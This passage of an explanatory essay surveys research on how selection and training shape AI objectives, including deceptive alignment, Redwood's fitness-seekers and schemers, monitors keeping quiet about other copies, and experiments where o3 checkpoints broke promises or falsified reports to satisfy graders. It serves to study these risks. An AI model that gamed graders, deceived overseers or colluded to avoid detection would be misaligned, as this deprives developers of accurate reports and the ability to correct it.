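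The difference can change what agents do. Suppose that helping takes 1 from the helper and gives the recipient 2.5, so that c/b is 0.4. The reward makes an agent help anyone who matches it at three or more of the six positions. Selection on a typical gene would favour helping only if relatedness exceeded 0.4, which requires a match at five or six positions. Agents that were more selective about whom they helped would therefore outcompete agents with this reward.

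The experiment could not test whether selection favours agents that value what they are selected for, because its population did not evolve. Rosseau and colleagues fixed the reward formula and the genotypes, and left evolving populations to future work. Their result shows that the agents learned to maximise the reward they were given.

A second experiment used 64 agents in eight communities, with a different genotype for each community. Agents had to treat all their partners alike, and they cooperated more when they interacted mostly within their own community. Even with no preference for their own community, agents would have an average similarity to their partners of about 0.49, although their relatedness would be close to zero. The reward would therefore favour helping once the benefit was slightly more than twice the cost.

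Designers who want a team to work well can depart further from biology. In *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, Butler and Egerstedt (2025) present a robot-control method that sets "relatedness" according to the importance of each robot's task, so it can exceed 1.

### Letting rewards compete

In *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026), selection acts on rewards. The system maintains a population of pairs, each consisting of a reward function written as a computer program and a policy trained to maximise it. In every generation, it tests every policy on every reward. A pair survives only if its policy scores higher on its reward than random behaviour does and no other policy in the population scores higher on that reward. A language model then uses the survivors to generate ideas for new kinds of reward, and another call to a language model turns these ideas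 into programs.

Suppose a population of three pairs has these scores, and random behaviour scores 1 on every reward:

| | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy A** | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| **Policy B** | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| **Policy C** | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Pairs A and C survive. Pair B does not, because policy C does better on reward B than policy B, which was trained for it. Without pair C, pair B would have survived with the same reward and policy. Here too, survival depends on which other pairs are present, although each reward remains fixed and surviving policies receive no further training.

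Similarly, in an experiment with a simulated card table, a policy trained on a reward called *The Composite Arithmetic Solver* also did well on several other rewards and displaced the policies that specialised in them. The population lost variety for a while, until new rewards restored it.

Bolouri and colleagues ran the system in the card environment and with three simulated bodies that had to balance or move. They measured diversity by how differently policies scored across the population's rewards. Averaged over the four environments, final diversity was 0.38, compared with 0.22 when the language model modified surviving rewards without an overall plan and 0.16 when it wrote new ones independently. The lead persisted in longer runs. They did only three runs per environment and measured each method's diversity against its own rewards, which makes the figures hard to compare directly.

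Bolouri and colleagues made a fairer comparison on ten card tasks chosen in advance. For each method, they trained a controller to switch between 15 surviving policies. After 10,000 episodes, the controller that used Habitats policies won 62 per cent of its comparisons with policies trained from scratch for 20,000 episodes. The controllers for the other two methods won 53 and 47 per cent.

The agents in Habitats don't value what they are selected for. One policy learned to make a simulated cheetah run backwards because it was rewarded for doing so, whereas the policy and its reward would survive as a pair as long as no other policy did better on that reward. This kind of selection doesn't favour running backwards over jumping or crawling, and it can preserve all three. The language model strongly influences which objectives are available. In the card environment, replacing Gemini 3.5 Flash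 with Gemini 4 Argon increased final diversity by 62 per cent.

These results all concern the reward used in training and do not show whether a network comes to pursue that reward as a goal.

### Visible AI and hidden preferences

Selection may also change the objectives of the people who use AI. Ao and Wu model a population in which some people are selfish and the rest are conditional cooperators, who want to cooperate if they expect the same in return. People cannot see each other's preferences, and they meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. In the paper's illustrative example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Conditional cooperators also feel a satisfaction worth 3 when both players cooperate, but this does not count towards their evolutionary success.

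Each person sends an AI agent to play for them. They can choose a "moral" AI, which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained one, and both sides see which kind the other has chosen before they act. If fewer than half the population are conditional cooperators, nobody would cooperate without AI, because the risk of meeting a selfish person is too high. The visible constraint lets a conditional cooperator safely cooperate with a moral AI.

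Suppose 30 per cent of the population are conditional cooperators. At equilibrium, about 53 per cent of them choose the moral AI, and no selfish person does. The average payoffs are:

| | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators with moral AI | 0.90 |
| Conditional cooperators with unconstrained AI | 1.32 |
| All conditional cooperators | 1.10 |
| Selfish people | 1.64 |

Conditional cooperators and selfish people both earn more on average than the 1 they would earn without AI, but selfish people gain more because they can exploit anyone who has a moral AI. Conditional cooperators therefore become less common. As their share falls, fewer of them choose the moral AI, and nobody chooses it once conditional cooperators fall to one sixth of the population. Everyone then defects and earns 1, so selection stops.

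Visible commitment helped the firm in the earlier example because its rival's most profitable reply was to retreat, but here a selfish opponent's most profitable reply is to defect. The conditional cooperators accept this risk because they get satisfaction from mutual cooperation. With that satisfaction included, both choices of AI are worth 1.8 to them, even though the moral AI earns less.

The remaining sixth of the population keep their cooperative preferences, because these no longer affect what anyone does. If conditional cooperators had started at only a tenth of the population, they would have stayed at a tenth. The final mixture of objectives depends on history as well as payoffs. Ao and Wu assume exactly two types, so both objectives are fixed in this model, and selection changes only how common each type is.

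The stopping point also depends on how visible and reliable the constraint is. If people see their opponent's choice of AI only 80 per cent of the time, the moral AI becomes unattractive sooner, and selection stops when conditional cooperators make up about 21 per cent of the population. If the moral AI lets its user choose freely one time in ten, it stays attractive for longer, and the share of conditional cooperators falls to about 15.5 per cent.

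A right to refuse can prevent the decline. If people can walk away after seeing the other side's AI, and the payoff from walking away is more than 0 but less than 3, there is an equilibrium in which everyone chooses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who hasn't. Selfish people then cooperate too, both types receive a payoff of 3, and selection favours neither. But Ao and Wu show that other equilibria still favour selfish people, and their model does not determine which equilibrium a population would reach.

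## Do trained networks pursue what training rewarded?

We know from the reward function what training favours, but not what the trained network aims at, if anything. It might pursue the reward itself, or another goal that happened to earn the reward during training. Or it might rely on many separate habits with no common goal. Networks of these three kinds could behave identically throughout training and differently afterwards.

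### Goals that fit the training data

*Risks from Learned Optimization* warned in 2019 that a learned optimiser could have a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. A learned optimiser is a network that searches for actions that serve a goal it represents. Training adjusts a network's parameters according to how the network behaves, so two goals that lead to the same behaviour on every training example earn the same reward.

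Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, recall two well-known cases of networks that learned the wrong thing. A game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right. A network meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays learned to recognise which hospital had taken them. Neither network has to be a learned optimiser, since running to the right could be a simple reflex.

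One reason to expect learned optimisers is that a network that searches for ways to achieve a goal can handle situations that never came up in training. A goal and a search procedure may also take up less of the network than a separate response for every situation, since 20 yes-or-no features are enough to produce more than a million possible situations. However, searching uses computation at every step, and a network can also cover many situations with overlapping rules of thumb.

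The hardest case to detect is a learned optimiser that knows it is in training. If low reward would lead training to change its goal, the optimiser has a reason to earn high reward whatever that goal is. In the extreme version, called *deceptive alignment*, a model behaves perfectly during training and evaluation but very differently after deployment.

### Reward as a step size

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that a network trained on reward need not come to value reward. On his account, rewarding a robot for putting away trash strengthens whatever computations led it to do so, such as recognising trash and moving towards it. The robot needn't represent the reward at all. He also denies that a reward function is best understood as a utility function, which measures how good each outcome is.

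The update rule of REINFORCE, the simple learning method from the experiments with small networks, shows what he means. Suppose a network takes action 1 with probability p and action 2 otherwise, and a single parameter, z, sets the log-odds of action 1. After an action that earns reward R, the method raises z by aR(1 − p) if the network took action 1, and lowers z by aRp if it took action 2. The learning rate, a, is a small constant. If the two actions earn R₁ and R₂, the average change in z is

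a × p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₂).

The reward scales the step, but the network may never receive the reward as an input. Suppose that action 1 is to overwrite the score with 1,000, action 2 is to do the task for a score of 1, and a is 0.1. If the network overwrites the score half of the time, the average change in z is about 25, so it soon overwrites the score nearly every time. If it overwrites the score one time in a million, the average change is about 0.0001. If it never does, the change is zero, however large the reward. Similarly, a policy with a share of zero in the replicator equation stays at zero.

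This argument applies best to methods that only reinforce past behaviour. A chess program that looks ahead for the moves with the highest predicted reward does have that reward as its goal, because its designers built the search to maximise it. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer gwern regards reward as the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

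Language models are trained on text about rewards, graders and AI training before reinforcement learning begins, so their reasoning can include questions such as "what will the grader check?" from the start. If this reasoning leads to higher scores, training will strengthen it along with the actions that follow.

A model that exploits a loophole is not necessarily pursuing reward. If it writes a test's expected outputs directly into its code, it may just have a habit of making tests pass. Turner would count an agent as a reward optimiser only if it reliably chose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward.

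### Is genetic fitness a target?

People who expect trained networks to have unintended goals often point to human evolution. Selection favoured genes that spread, yet people use contraception. Others reply that this comparison misdescribes selection, because genetic fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and was never a target.

Suppose a breeder has 100 light moths and 100 dark ones, and lets 90 of the light moths and 60 of the dark ones breed. If every pair has the same number of offspring, light moths are 1.5 times as fit as dark ones. The breeder is selecting for lightness, and this ratio measures how strongly. If the breeder later prefers dark moths, they become the fitter ones, so fitter moths still spread even though the trait under selection has reversed.

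Natural selection can reverse in the same way without a breeder. When few bacteria make a certain toxin, selection may favour those that make both the toxin and its antidote. Once all the survivors are immune, making the toxin wastes energy, and once none of them make the toxin, making the antidote wastes energy too. After the bacteria lose both, the population is vulnerable to the toxin again.

On this view, we should expect animals to value things that selection favoured for a long time, such as food, status and the survival of their offspring, and people still value all three. Developers can also hold their criterion constant, which evolution does not do, so a network might acquire the intended goal more reliably than people acquired the goal of spreading their genes.

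One objection is that some human drives are very general. Curiosity and the fear of death don't prescribe particular actions, so they could lead people to eradicate smallpox once they knew how, although their ancestors had never done anything similar. A general drive in an AI system could also lead to actions unlike any that training rewarded. Another objection is that hardly any men try to have hundreds of children by donating to sperm banks, although a man who valued spreading his genes could easily do so.

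Defenders of the first view can answer that no sperm banks existed while selection was shaping human drives. But they then have to accept that agents with the drives selection gave them may stop maximising fitness when their options change, whether or not we call fitness the target. To predict what such agents will do instead, we need to know what their drives are and how general each one is.

### How a pattern of thought gains influence

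In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the *behavioral selection model* as a way to reason about such drives in AI. In this model, the competing units are patterns of thought inside a network, such as a goal, a habit or a rule of thumb. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) summarises the model and develops one part of it.

Suppose an AI agent is learning to fix software bugs, and a pattern of thought leads it to consider what the tests check. It reads the test file, writes code that passes and receives a reward. The training update then makes the whole sequence more likely, including the thought that began it. Patterns that repeatedly cause rewarded actions therefore gain influence over the network that developers eventually deploy, while patterns that cause unrewarded actions lose it.

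According to the model, three main families of patterns would do best under this process. A *fitness-seeker* wants to be selected, or wants something closely tied to selection, such as reward. A *schemer* wants something else in the long run and seeks selection because it leads to power. The third family, sometimes called *kludges*, consists of mixtures of narrower motives that together produce the behaviour training rewards.

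Suppose the coding agent trains on 1,000 tasks. In 900 of them, a proper fix passes the tests. In the other 100, the tests contain mistakes, and only code written to match those mistakes passes. An agent that always tries to do what the user wants passes 900. The other three kinds can all pass 1,000, but they may behave differently later:

| Motive | Tasks passed in training | If nobody will score the work | If given control of its own score |
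|---|---|---|---|
| Do what the user wants | 900 | Does the task | Leaves the score alone |
| Get reward | 1,000 | Hard to predict | Sets the score to its maximum |
| Gain long-term power | 1,000 | Pursues power if it is safe to do so | Behaves well to avoid detection |
| A mixture of habits | 1,000 | Mostly acts as it did in training | Depends on which habits apply |

The training record is evidence against the first motive, but it fits the other three equally well. If the 100 faulty tests were corrected, the well-intentioned agent would also pass all 1,000 tasks. Training would then no longer disfavour it, and the record would fit all four motives equally well.

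Developers can also try to remove the conflict by telling the agent during training that exploiting faulty tests is acceptable. An agent that follows instructions will then exploit the tests and keep its reward. Redwood Research thinks this technique, *inoculation prompting*, can help well-intentioned motives survive. Højmark and colleagues note that it can still lead to undesirable behaviour in new situations.

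### Varieties of fitness-seeker

Wanting reward is only one way to be a fitness-seeker. An agent might want a high score on the current training episode, which usually means one attempt at a task. Or it might care only about how strongly training will reinforce the action it is taking now. In basic reinforcement learning, this depends on the *return*,

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ makes later rewards count for less. Language models often receive a single reward at the end of an episode. If there is also no discounting, every action has the same return, so agents with these two goals behave identically in training.

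The goals could lead to different behaviour if, late in a task, an agent found a way to raise the score it had been given for an earlier step. An agent pursuing a higher total score would raise it, but one pursuing only a higher return on its present action would gain nothing by doing so, because that return excludes earlier rewards.

A third possibility is an agent that wants to be the version that does the work after release, even if it has to give up reward. Redwood Research calls it a deployment influence-seeker and considers it harder to detect. Developers could run what Redwood calls an *honest test*, in which they truthfully offer an AI control of its own training in an isolated environment. An ideal reward-seeker would set its reward to the maximum, even if developers then refused to release it, while an influence-seeker would behave well to get released.

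Suppose that 60 of 100 candidate networks are reward-seekers, 10 are influence-seekers and 30 want to do what users want. If an honest test exposed every reward-seeker and developers discarded them, the share of influence-seekers would rise from 10 to 25 per cent. The test would still be useful, because the share of networks that want to do what users want would rise from 30 to 75 per cent.

Redwood Research is more worried about developers training against the test. A reward-seeker might then learn to distrust such offers while still wanting reward, or training might turn it into an influence-seeker. A model's motive also matters when one copy monitors another. A reward-seeking monitor has little reason to hide the other copy's misbehaviour, because it gets reward for reporting it. An influence-seeker might keep quiet to stop developers from withdrawing both copies.

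These cases are idealised, and Redwood Research expects real motives to be mixed. In another 2026 post, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, it judges that the misalignment of current systems is somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles fitness-seeking.

### Can we count the possible goals?

If several motives predict the same training record, the record doesn't change the odds between them. By Bayes' rule, those odds then depend on how likely training was to produce each motive. Redwood Research uses the term "implicit priors" for the properties of a motive, other than the behaviour it produces, that favour it over another.

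One argument for expecting schemers is that almost any long-term goal can give an agent a reason to do well in training, while only a few goals make it a fitness-seeker. If there were 1,000 suitable long-term goals for every fitness-seeking goal, and all were equally likely, schemers would be 1,000 times as likely as fitness-seekers.

But the goals may not be equally likely. Unlike a fitness-seeker, a schemer must also reason that it should seek selection only while doing so serves its real goal. The model never uses that condition during training, so Redwood Research suggests that it may gradually disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker. If this made each kind of schemer 1,000 times less likely, it would exactly cancel schemers' advantage in numbers. Nobody has a good estimate of how large that advantage is or how much less likely each kind of schemer is.

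Mixtures of habits are even harder to compare with the other two. A single goal that applies everywhere might prevail because training reinforces it in more situations. But if habits already earn full reward, R₁ and R₂ in the formula above are equal, and training does not, on average, favour a more general goal.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) counts dynamical systems rather than goals, and concludes instead that we should not expect AI systems to act as optimisers without considerable effort. Language models are dynamical systems, which move from state to state as they produce text. The dynamical systems that optimise a fixed loss form a set of measure zero, meaning that a random draw would almost never produce one.

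This is a fair reason not to assume that optimisation arises without effort, but developers make considerable efforts, and training is very different from drawing a network at random. A network with random parameters would almost never translate French either, yet training produces networks that do. We can't draw a conclusion from any of these counts without knowing how likely training is to produce each possibility, which is the question in dispute.

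### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Experiments can distinguish between motives that fit the same training record. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this by changing what models believed about their *grader*, the automated process that scores their answers. They count a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on those beliefs.

Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. The first copy's documents described a grader that prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, and users who prefer ordinary loops. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then wrote code. The first copy should use more list comprehensions than the second if the models follow the grader, and fewer if they follow users.

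The method relies on contrasting the authorities' preferences, because in early trials, when the documents described only one authority's preference, models often inferred that the other authorities agreed with it. Højmark and colleagues also avoided stating the preferences in a prompt, because capable models may recognise a test and act on what they think the evaluator wants. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies could not just imitate behaviour they had read about there.

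To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on average. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader. That seems plausible, but it suggests comparisons between versions are more reliable than a single score.

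They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of OpenAI's o3 model during reinforcement learning for capabilities, with no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions of disagreement. Across 14 sets of tasks, the models sided with the grader more strongly as training went on, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

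Coding style is harmless, so they also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it could finish the task only by breaking the promise. The documents either described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty, or the reverse:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
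|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Both checkpoints broke their promise less often in the right-hand column, whereas a model that followed the company's leaders would have broken it more often there. For the early checkpoint, the odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high when the grader rewarded finishing, and for the late one they were about 68 times as high. A second test, in which the model could complete its task by falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

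The late checkpoint broke the promise close to 87 per cent of the time before it saw any documents. Learning that the grader rewarded finishing therefore changed little, and most of the effect came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. The model may already have assumed that graders reward finished tasks, which would explain this result, but the rates alone don't prove it.

Training a model to exploit loopholes also made it more responsive to graders in general. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research had trained in this way. When the models chose between comprehensions and loops in code, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

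These results are strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend on what it thinks its grader rewards. They are weaker evidence that models meet Turner's definition of a reward optimiser, because in the promise test the model earned its reward by doing the task. One late o3 checkpoint came closer to meeting it. A user asked for an odd number, but visible metadata showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model disregarded the user's request in order to satisfy the grader. The example was hand-picked, so we can't infer from it how often models do this.

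### Steady errors and noisy ones

If a network steadily pursues the wrong goal, we might expect it to fail in the same way each time. Hägele and colleagues looked for such consistency by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

*Bias* is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and *variance* measures how widely its answers spread around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance. One that answers 7 and 13 equally often has no bias and a variance of 9. Both models are always off by 3, but only the first errs in the same direction every time. Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as the fraction of error that comes from variance, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

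The researchers measured how incoherent models' errors were on exam questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Models may reason longer simply because a question is harder. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment, which groups questions by how much reasoning they received, does not establish the paper's conclusion. Hägele and colleagues partly address this by comparing attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer than usual reasoning were about as accurate as shorter ones but much less consistent. But giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in most of them. Long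 reasoning may therefore often result from uncertainty rather than cause it.

In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

In their most direct test of a learned optimiser, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimisation program. The networks saw examples of the program moving step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function, and had to predict each next step. They then took steps of their own. Larger networks came closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they improved faster at identifying the target than at reaching it reliably.

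Averaging several attempts reduces variance without changing bias. If squared bias is 0.02 and variance is 0.08, incoherence (variance as a share of total error) is 80 per cent. Averaging eight independent attempts cuts variance to 0.01 and incoherence to 33 per cent. This works for exam answers but often not for actions in the world, because an agent may be unable to undo and repeat them.

Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that advanced AI systems will be more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. Critics doubt that the measure supports this prediction. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that a model with tiny bias and slightly larger variance would count as very incoherent, while a rock would count as perfectly coherent. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the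 observation but argues that the measure combines failures that have different causes and remedies. In the discussion of the first critique, a commenter who appears to be one of the researchers agrees that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment.

If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, a model's incoherence on a task equals its success rate. A model that fails with probability f has a squared bias of f² and a variance of f(1 − f), which add up to a total error of f. Its incoherence, the variance's share of that error, is therefore 1 − f. A model that deliberately sabotaged a task in one of every hundred attempts, and otherwise succeeded, would be 99 per cent incoherent by this measure. The late o3 checkpoint that broke its promise 87 per cent of the time would be only 13 per cent incoherent, if we count keeping the promise as success.

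A policy can also act randomly while maximising a fixed objective. In the earlier example of copies that share the same luck, the policy that maximises expected log growth chooses the task 80 per cent of the time. If an evaluator counted choosing the task as success, this policy would also be 80 per cent incoherent.

The choice of tasks matters too. Hägele and colleagues believe the goals in their tasks were well specified, and expect bias to dominate in capable models if training rewards the wrong thing. In the o3 experiments, what the grader rewarded conflicted with what the developers wanted. The two papers are therefore compatible, since a model can make mostly random mistakes when the reward matches the developers' intention and still depart from that intention quite predictably when it doesn't.

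### What behaviour can reveal

A training record can rule out motives that would have earned too little reward, such as that of the coding agent that refused to exploit faulty tests. Changing a model's beliefs can also show whether it follows its grader or its developers when they disagree. But this test may not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another goal. Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking to include both.

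A model's written reasoning can help show what it is pursuing, but it is incomplete. In tests for reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints mentioned their grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. Models can also try to pass such tests, as in one transcript where a model chose what users wanted because it thought graders would reward that choice.

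Evidence from inside networks avoids some of these problems. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. For a later model, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic altered the internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The representation therefore affects what the model does. But a schemer would also need to represent its grader, so the experiment doesn't show what the model's ultimate goal is, or whether it has one.

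Any goal that researchers found might also change after training. The behavioral selection model leaves out much of what happens when an agent reflects on its motives, or when copies influence one another through shared memory and messages. Human motives, for comparison, owe much to culture as well as to natural selection. Redwood Research doubts that fitness-seeking would survive much reflection, partly because an agent that cares only about its current reward has little reason to preserve that goal. If the agent also had even a slight interest in the long term, that interest might eventually become dominant.

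## What happens when populations of AI policies are selected?

After training ends, developers, customers and rival companies keep selecting among AI systems. This later selection acts on populations of interacting policies, which is the situation the exact results describe. Whether those results apply depends partly on who does the selecting.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that the most influential AI agents of the future will probably be selfish. He reasons that natural selection may come to dominate AI development, because competition between companies and between countries weakens safety measures, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. Male lions that kill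 the cubs of their rivals are selfish in this sense.

Natural selection occurs when a population meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and different variants spread at different rates. Hendrycks thinks AI systems will easily meet all three, since companies adapt models to different uses, build new versions from old ones and drop the products that do badly. A new system meets the resemblance condition if it reuses an old one's training data or imitates its behaviour, even if it isn't an exact copy.

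He gives the example of two agents, one told never to break the law and the other told not to get caught breaking it. The second has more options, so it will generally do better. Similarly, an AI system that a company can easily switch off is less likely to stay in use than one the company depends on for its daily operations.

But Lewontin's conditions don't determine what the survivors will be like. Both the rock-paper-scissors population and the one in which helpers took over met all three. Hendrycks accepts that natural selection sometimes produces altruism, but argues that AI development lacks the circumstances needed for it. His definition of selfishness also includes favouring one's relatives. If the agents carrying a policy made sacrifices for their own copies at the expense of people, the policy would be selfish in his sense, but the agents would not be maximising their own payoffs.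 So even if he is right about how AI agents will treat people, we still don't know which objective would describe them.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum, and that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. It is less Darwinian when intelligent agents direct it, as people do when they domesticate animals. If a breeder lets the docile animals reproduce, fierce competition for the breeder's favour makes the animals more docile. Boudry and Friederich think selection of AI systems may work the same way, even in a fiercely competitive market, because the people doing the selecting can foresee some of its effects. They agree with Hendrycks, however, that superintelligent AI systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

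Müller, Steels and Szathmáry drew a similar distinction in the journal PNAS in April 2026. They distinguish breeders, who set the selection criterion and control the copying, from ecosystems, where nobody does either. Boudry replied to them in the same journal in July.

A breeder can still get the wrong result, because it can select only for what it is able to observe. Hendrycks points out that a system which merely appears useful may spread as well as one that is useful. Suppose a company wants its systems to obey its rules. Each copy of an obedient system wins 100 new users a month. Each copy of another system, which breaks rules when that pays, wins 120, unless the company catches it first and withdraws it. If the company catches a fraction q of these copies, they win 120(1 − q) users each on average, which is more than 100 whenever q is below one sixth. A company that catches one in ten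 will therefore breed rule-breakers, and a company that catches one in five will breed obedient systems, although both want the same thing. (If catching one copy led the company to withdraw them all, the copies would share the same luck, and these averages would not show which system lasts.)

Hendrycks also expects the companies that select AI systems to compete with one another. If careful companies lose customers to careless ones, the careless companies' systems will become the most common, whatever the careful ones prefer. Boudry and Friederich compare AI with nuclear energy and aviation, two other risky technologies that developed in competitive markets. The comparison is more helpful for failures that everyone can see, such as a plane crash, than for an AI system that breaks rules without anyone noticing.

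### Do the conditions of the exact results hold?

The simplest exact results assume that offspring always have their parent's policy. This describes a company running thousands of copies of the same network well, but it fits less well when a company replaces one version with the next. Boudry and Friederich note that new AI systems may differ greatly from old ones, and that developers borrow improvements from many sources, so lines of descent become tangled. They think natural selection then "loses traction".

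Borrowing is a bigger problem for lineage fitness, which depends on ancestry, than for relatedness, which doesn't. Borrowing also tends to spread one behaviour at a time, so relatedness (r) may differ from trait to trait, as it does in the green-beard effect.

The relatedness of AI agents, r, is also easy to overestimate. Suppose 60 per cent of all agents run the same model, and agents meet at random. Agents with this model meet a copy of themselves 60 per cent of the time, but agents with other models meet that model just as often, so r is 0. Relatedness would be positive if, for instance, a firm used one model for a whole team of agents that mostly worked together.

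Some of the results also require weak selection. Selection between products can be strong, as when Internet Explorer, an example Hendrycks uses, went from dominance to its final version in 2022. Weak selection can still be fast. A policy that leaves one per cent more copies than its rivals per generation needs about 920 generations to grow from one per cent of the population to 99 per cent, which would take less than six weeks if each generation lasted an hour.

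Finally, the objective can stay fixed only if the underlying payoffs do. Internet Explorer declined partly because websites changed and it could no longer display many of them properly. A breeder, like the breeder of moths, can change what it selects for, and in a market nobody can keep the criterion the same for everyone. In experiments, researchers can control all of these conditions.

### Users who imitate successful users

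In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users whose AI assistants played games on their behalf. The language models Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote the strategies. Half of the prompts asked for a "Collective" attitude, using words such as "altruistic", and half for a "Selfish" one. Each model described a strategy in words, then turned it into a short program. The researchers collected 512 programs for each combination of game, model and attitude.

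Each game lasted 20 rounds, and in every round players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. In the public goods game, each player either keeps one unit or contributes it, and the game doubles all contributions and divides them equally. In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 if at least half of the group contributes, and anyone who doesn't contribute receives an extra 1. In the common pool game, players harvest a resource that grows back unless they take too much.

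Users formed random groups of either 4 or 64, and each played at least four games per generation. Each user then compared payoffs with one other user, chosen at random, and sometimes copied that user's model and attitude. If the two had done equally well, the chance of copying was 50 per cent, and the largest possible difference in payoff raised it to 73 per cent. After 2,000 generations, the averages over 100 runs were:

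| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Welfare is the group's total payoff on a scale from the lowest possible total (0 per cent) to the highest (100 per cent). In groups of 64, the Selfish attitude won in all three games and welfare was poor. Small groups had much better results, even though selection did not strongly favour Collective users. If users had copied each other without regard to payoffs, half would have been Collective on average. Only the common pool game, with groups of four, ended above that level.

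Group size matters because the programs respond to what others have done. Suppose Collective users contribute as long as everyone else did in the previous round, which is roughly how Gemini's Collective programs play the public goods game. Four such players each earn 2 per round, or 40 over 20 rounds. If one never contributed, it would earn 2.5 in the first round but only 1 in each of the other 19, a total of 21.5. Cooperating therefore earns more, even though partners meet at random and r is 0.

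But one member who never contributes is enough to end cooperation. If a tenth of users never contribute, a Collective user's partners will all be cooperative 73 per cent of the time in a group of four, and about 0.1 per cent of the time in a group of 64. More tolerant programs would keep contributing, but then a selfish member could exploit them in every round.

Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection helped Collective users in the small groups, since groups made up entirely of them sometimes formed and did very well. But their own check makes it doubtful that these lucky groupings were essential. When users played at least 16 games per generation instead of four, which evens out such luck, the share of Collective users in small groups changed by no more than two percentage points in any game. The outcome seems to have depended on how much each kind of user earned on average.

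The strength of selection made a larger difference. When users were four times as sensitive to differences in payoff, the share of Collective users in the small-group common pool game fell from 56 to 12 per cent, but welfare rose from 91 to 94 per cent. Gemini's Selfish programs had taken over, and in small groups they managed the resource very well. The attitude in a prompt is therefore a poor predictor of how the resulting program behaves.

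A player's own total payoff is the obvious candidate for a single objective that could summarise the surviving policies, and it fits some of the results. In the collective risk game with groups of 64, very few players contributed by the end, so a player who started to contribute would have lost 1 per round without bringing the group to the threshold of 32. Leaving some of a common resource to grow back can also increase a player's own total payoff over 20 rounds.

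Willis and colleagues did not test whether the surviving programs were best replies, and there is reason to doubt that they were, because users copied a model and an attitude rather than a specific program. A user who switched to GPT with a Selfish prompt received a random program from the 512 in that set, so an excellent program could stay with its user but could not spread to others.

A direct test would be to add each of the 3,072 programs for a game to the final population, one at a time, and check whether any earned more than the residents. If none did, own payoff would pass the first half of the matching test, at least among these programs. The researchers could then run selection again with users meeting others with the same program half the time. Survivors should then behave like players with the Grafen 1979 payoff at r = 0.5, and own payoff should no longer fit.

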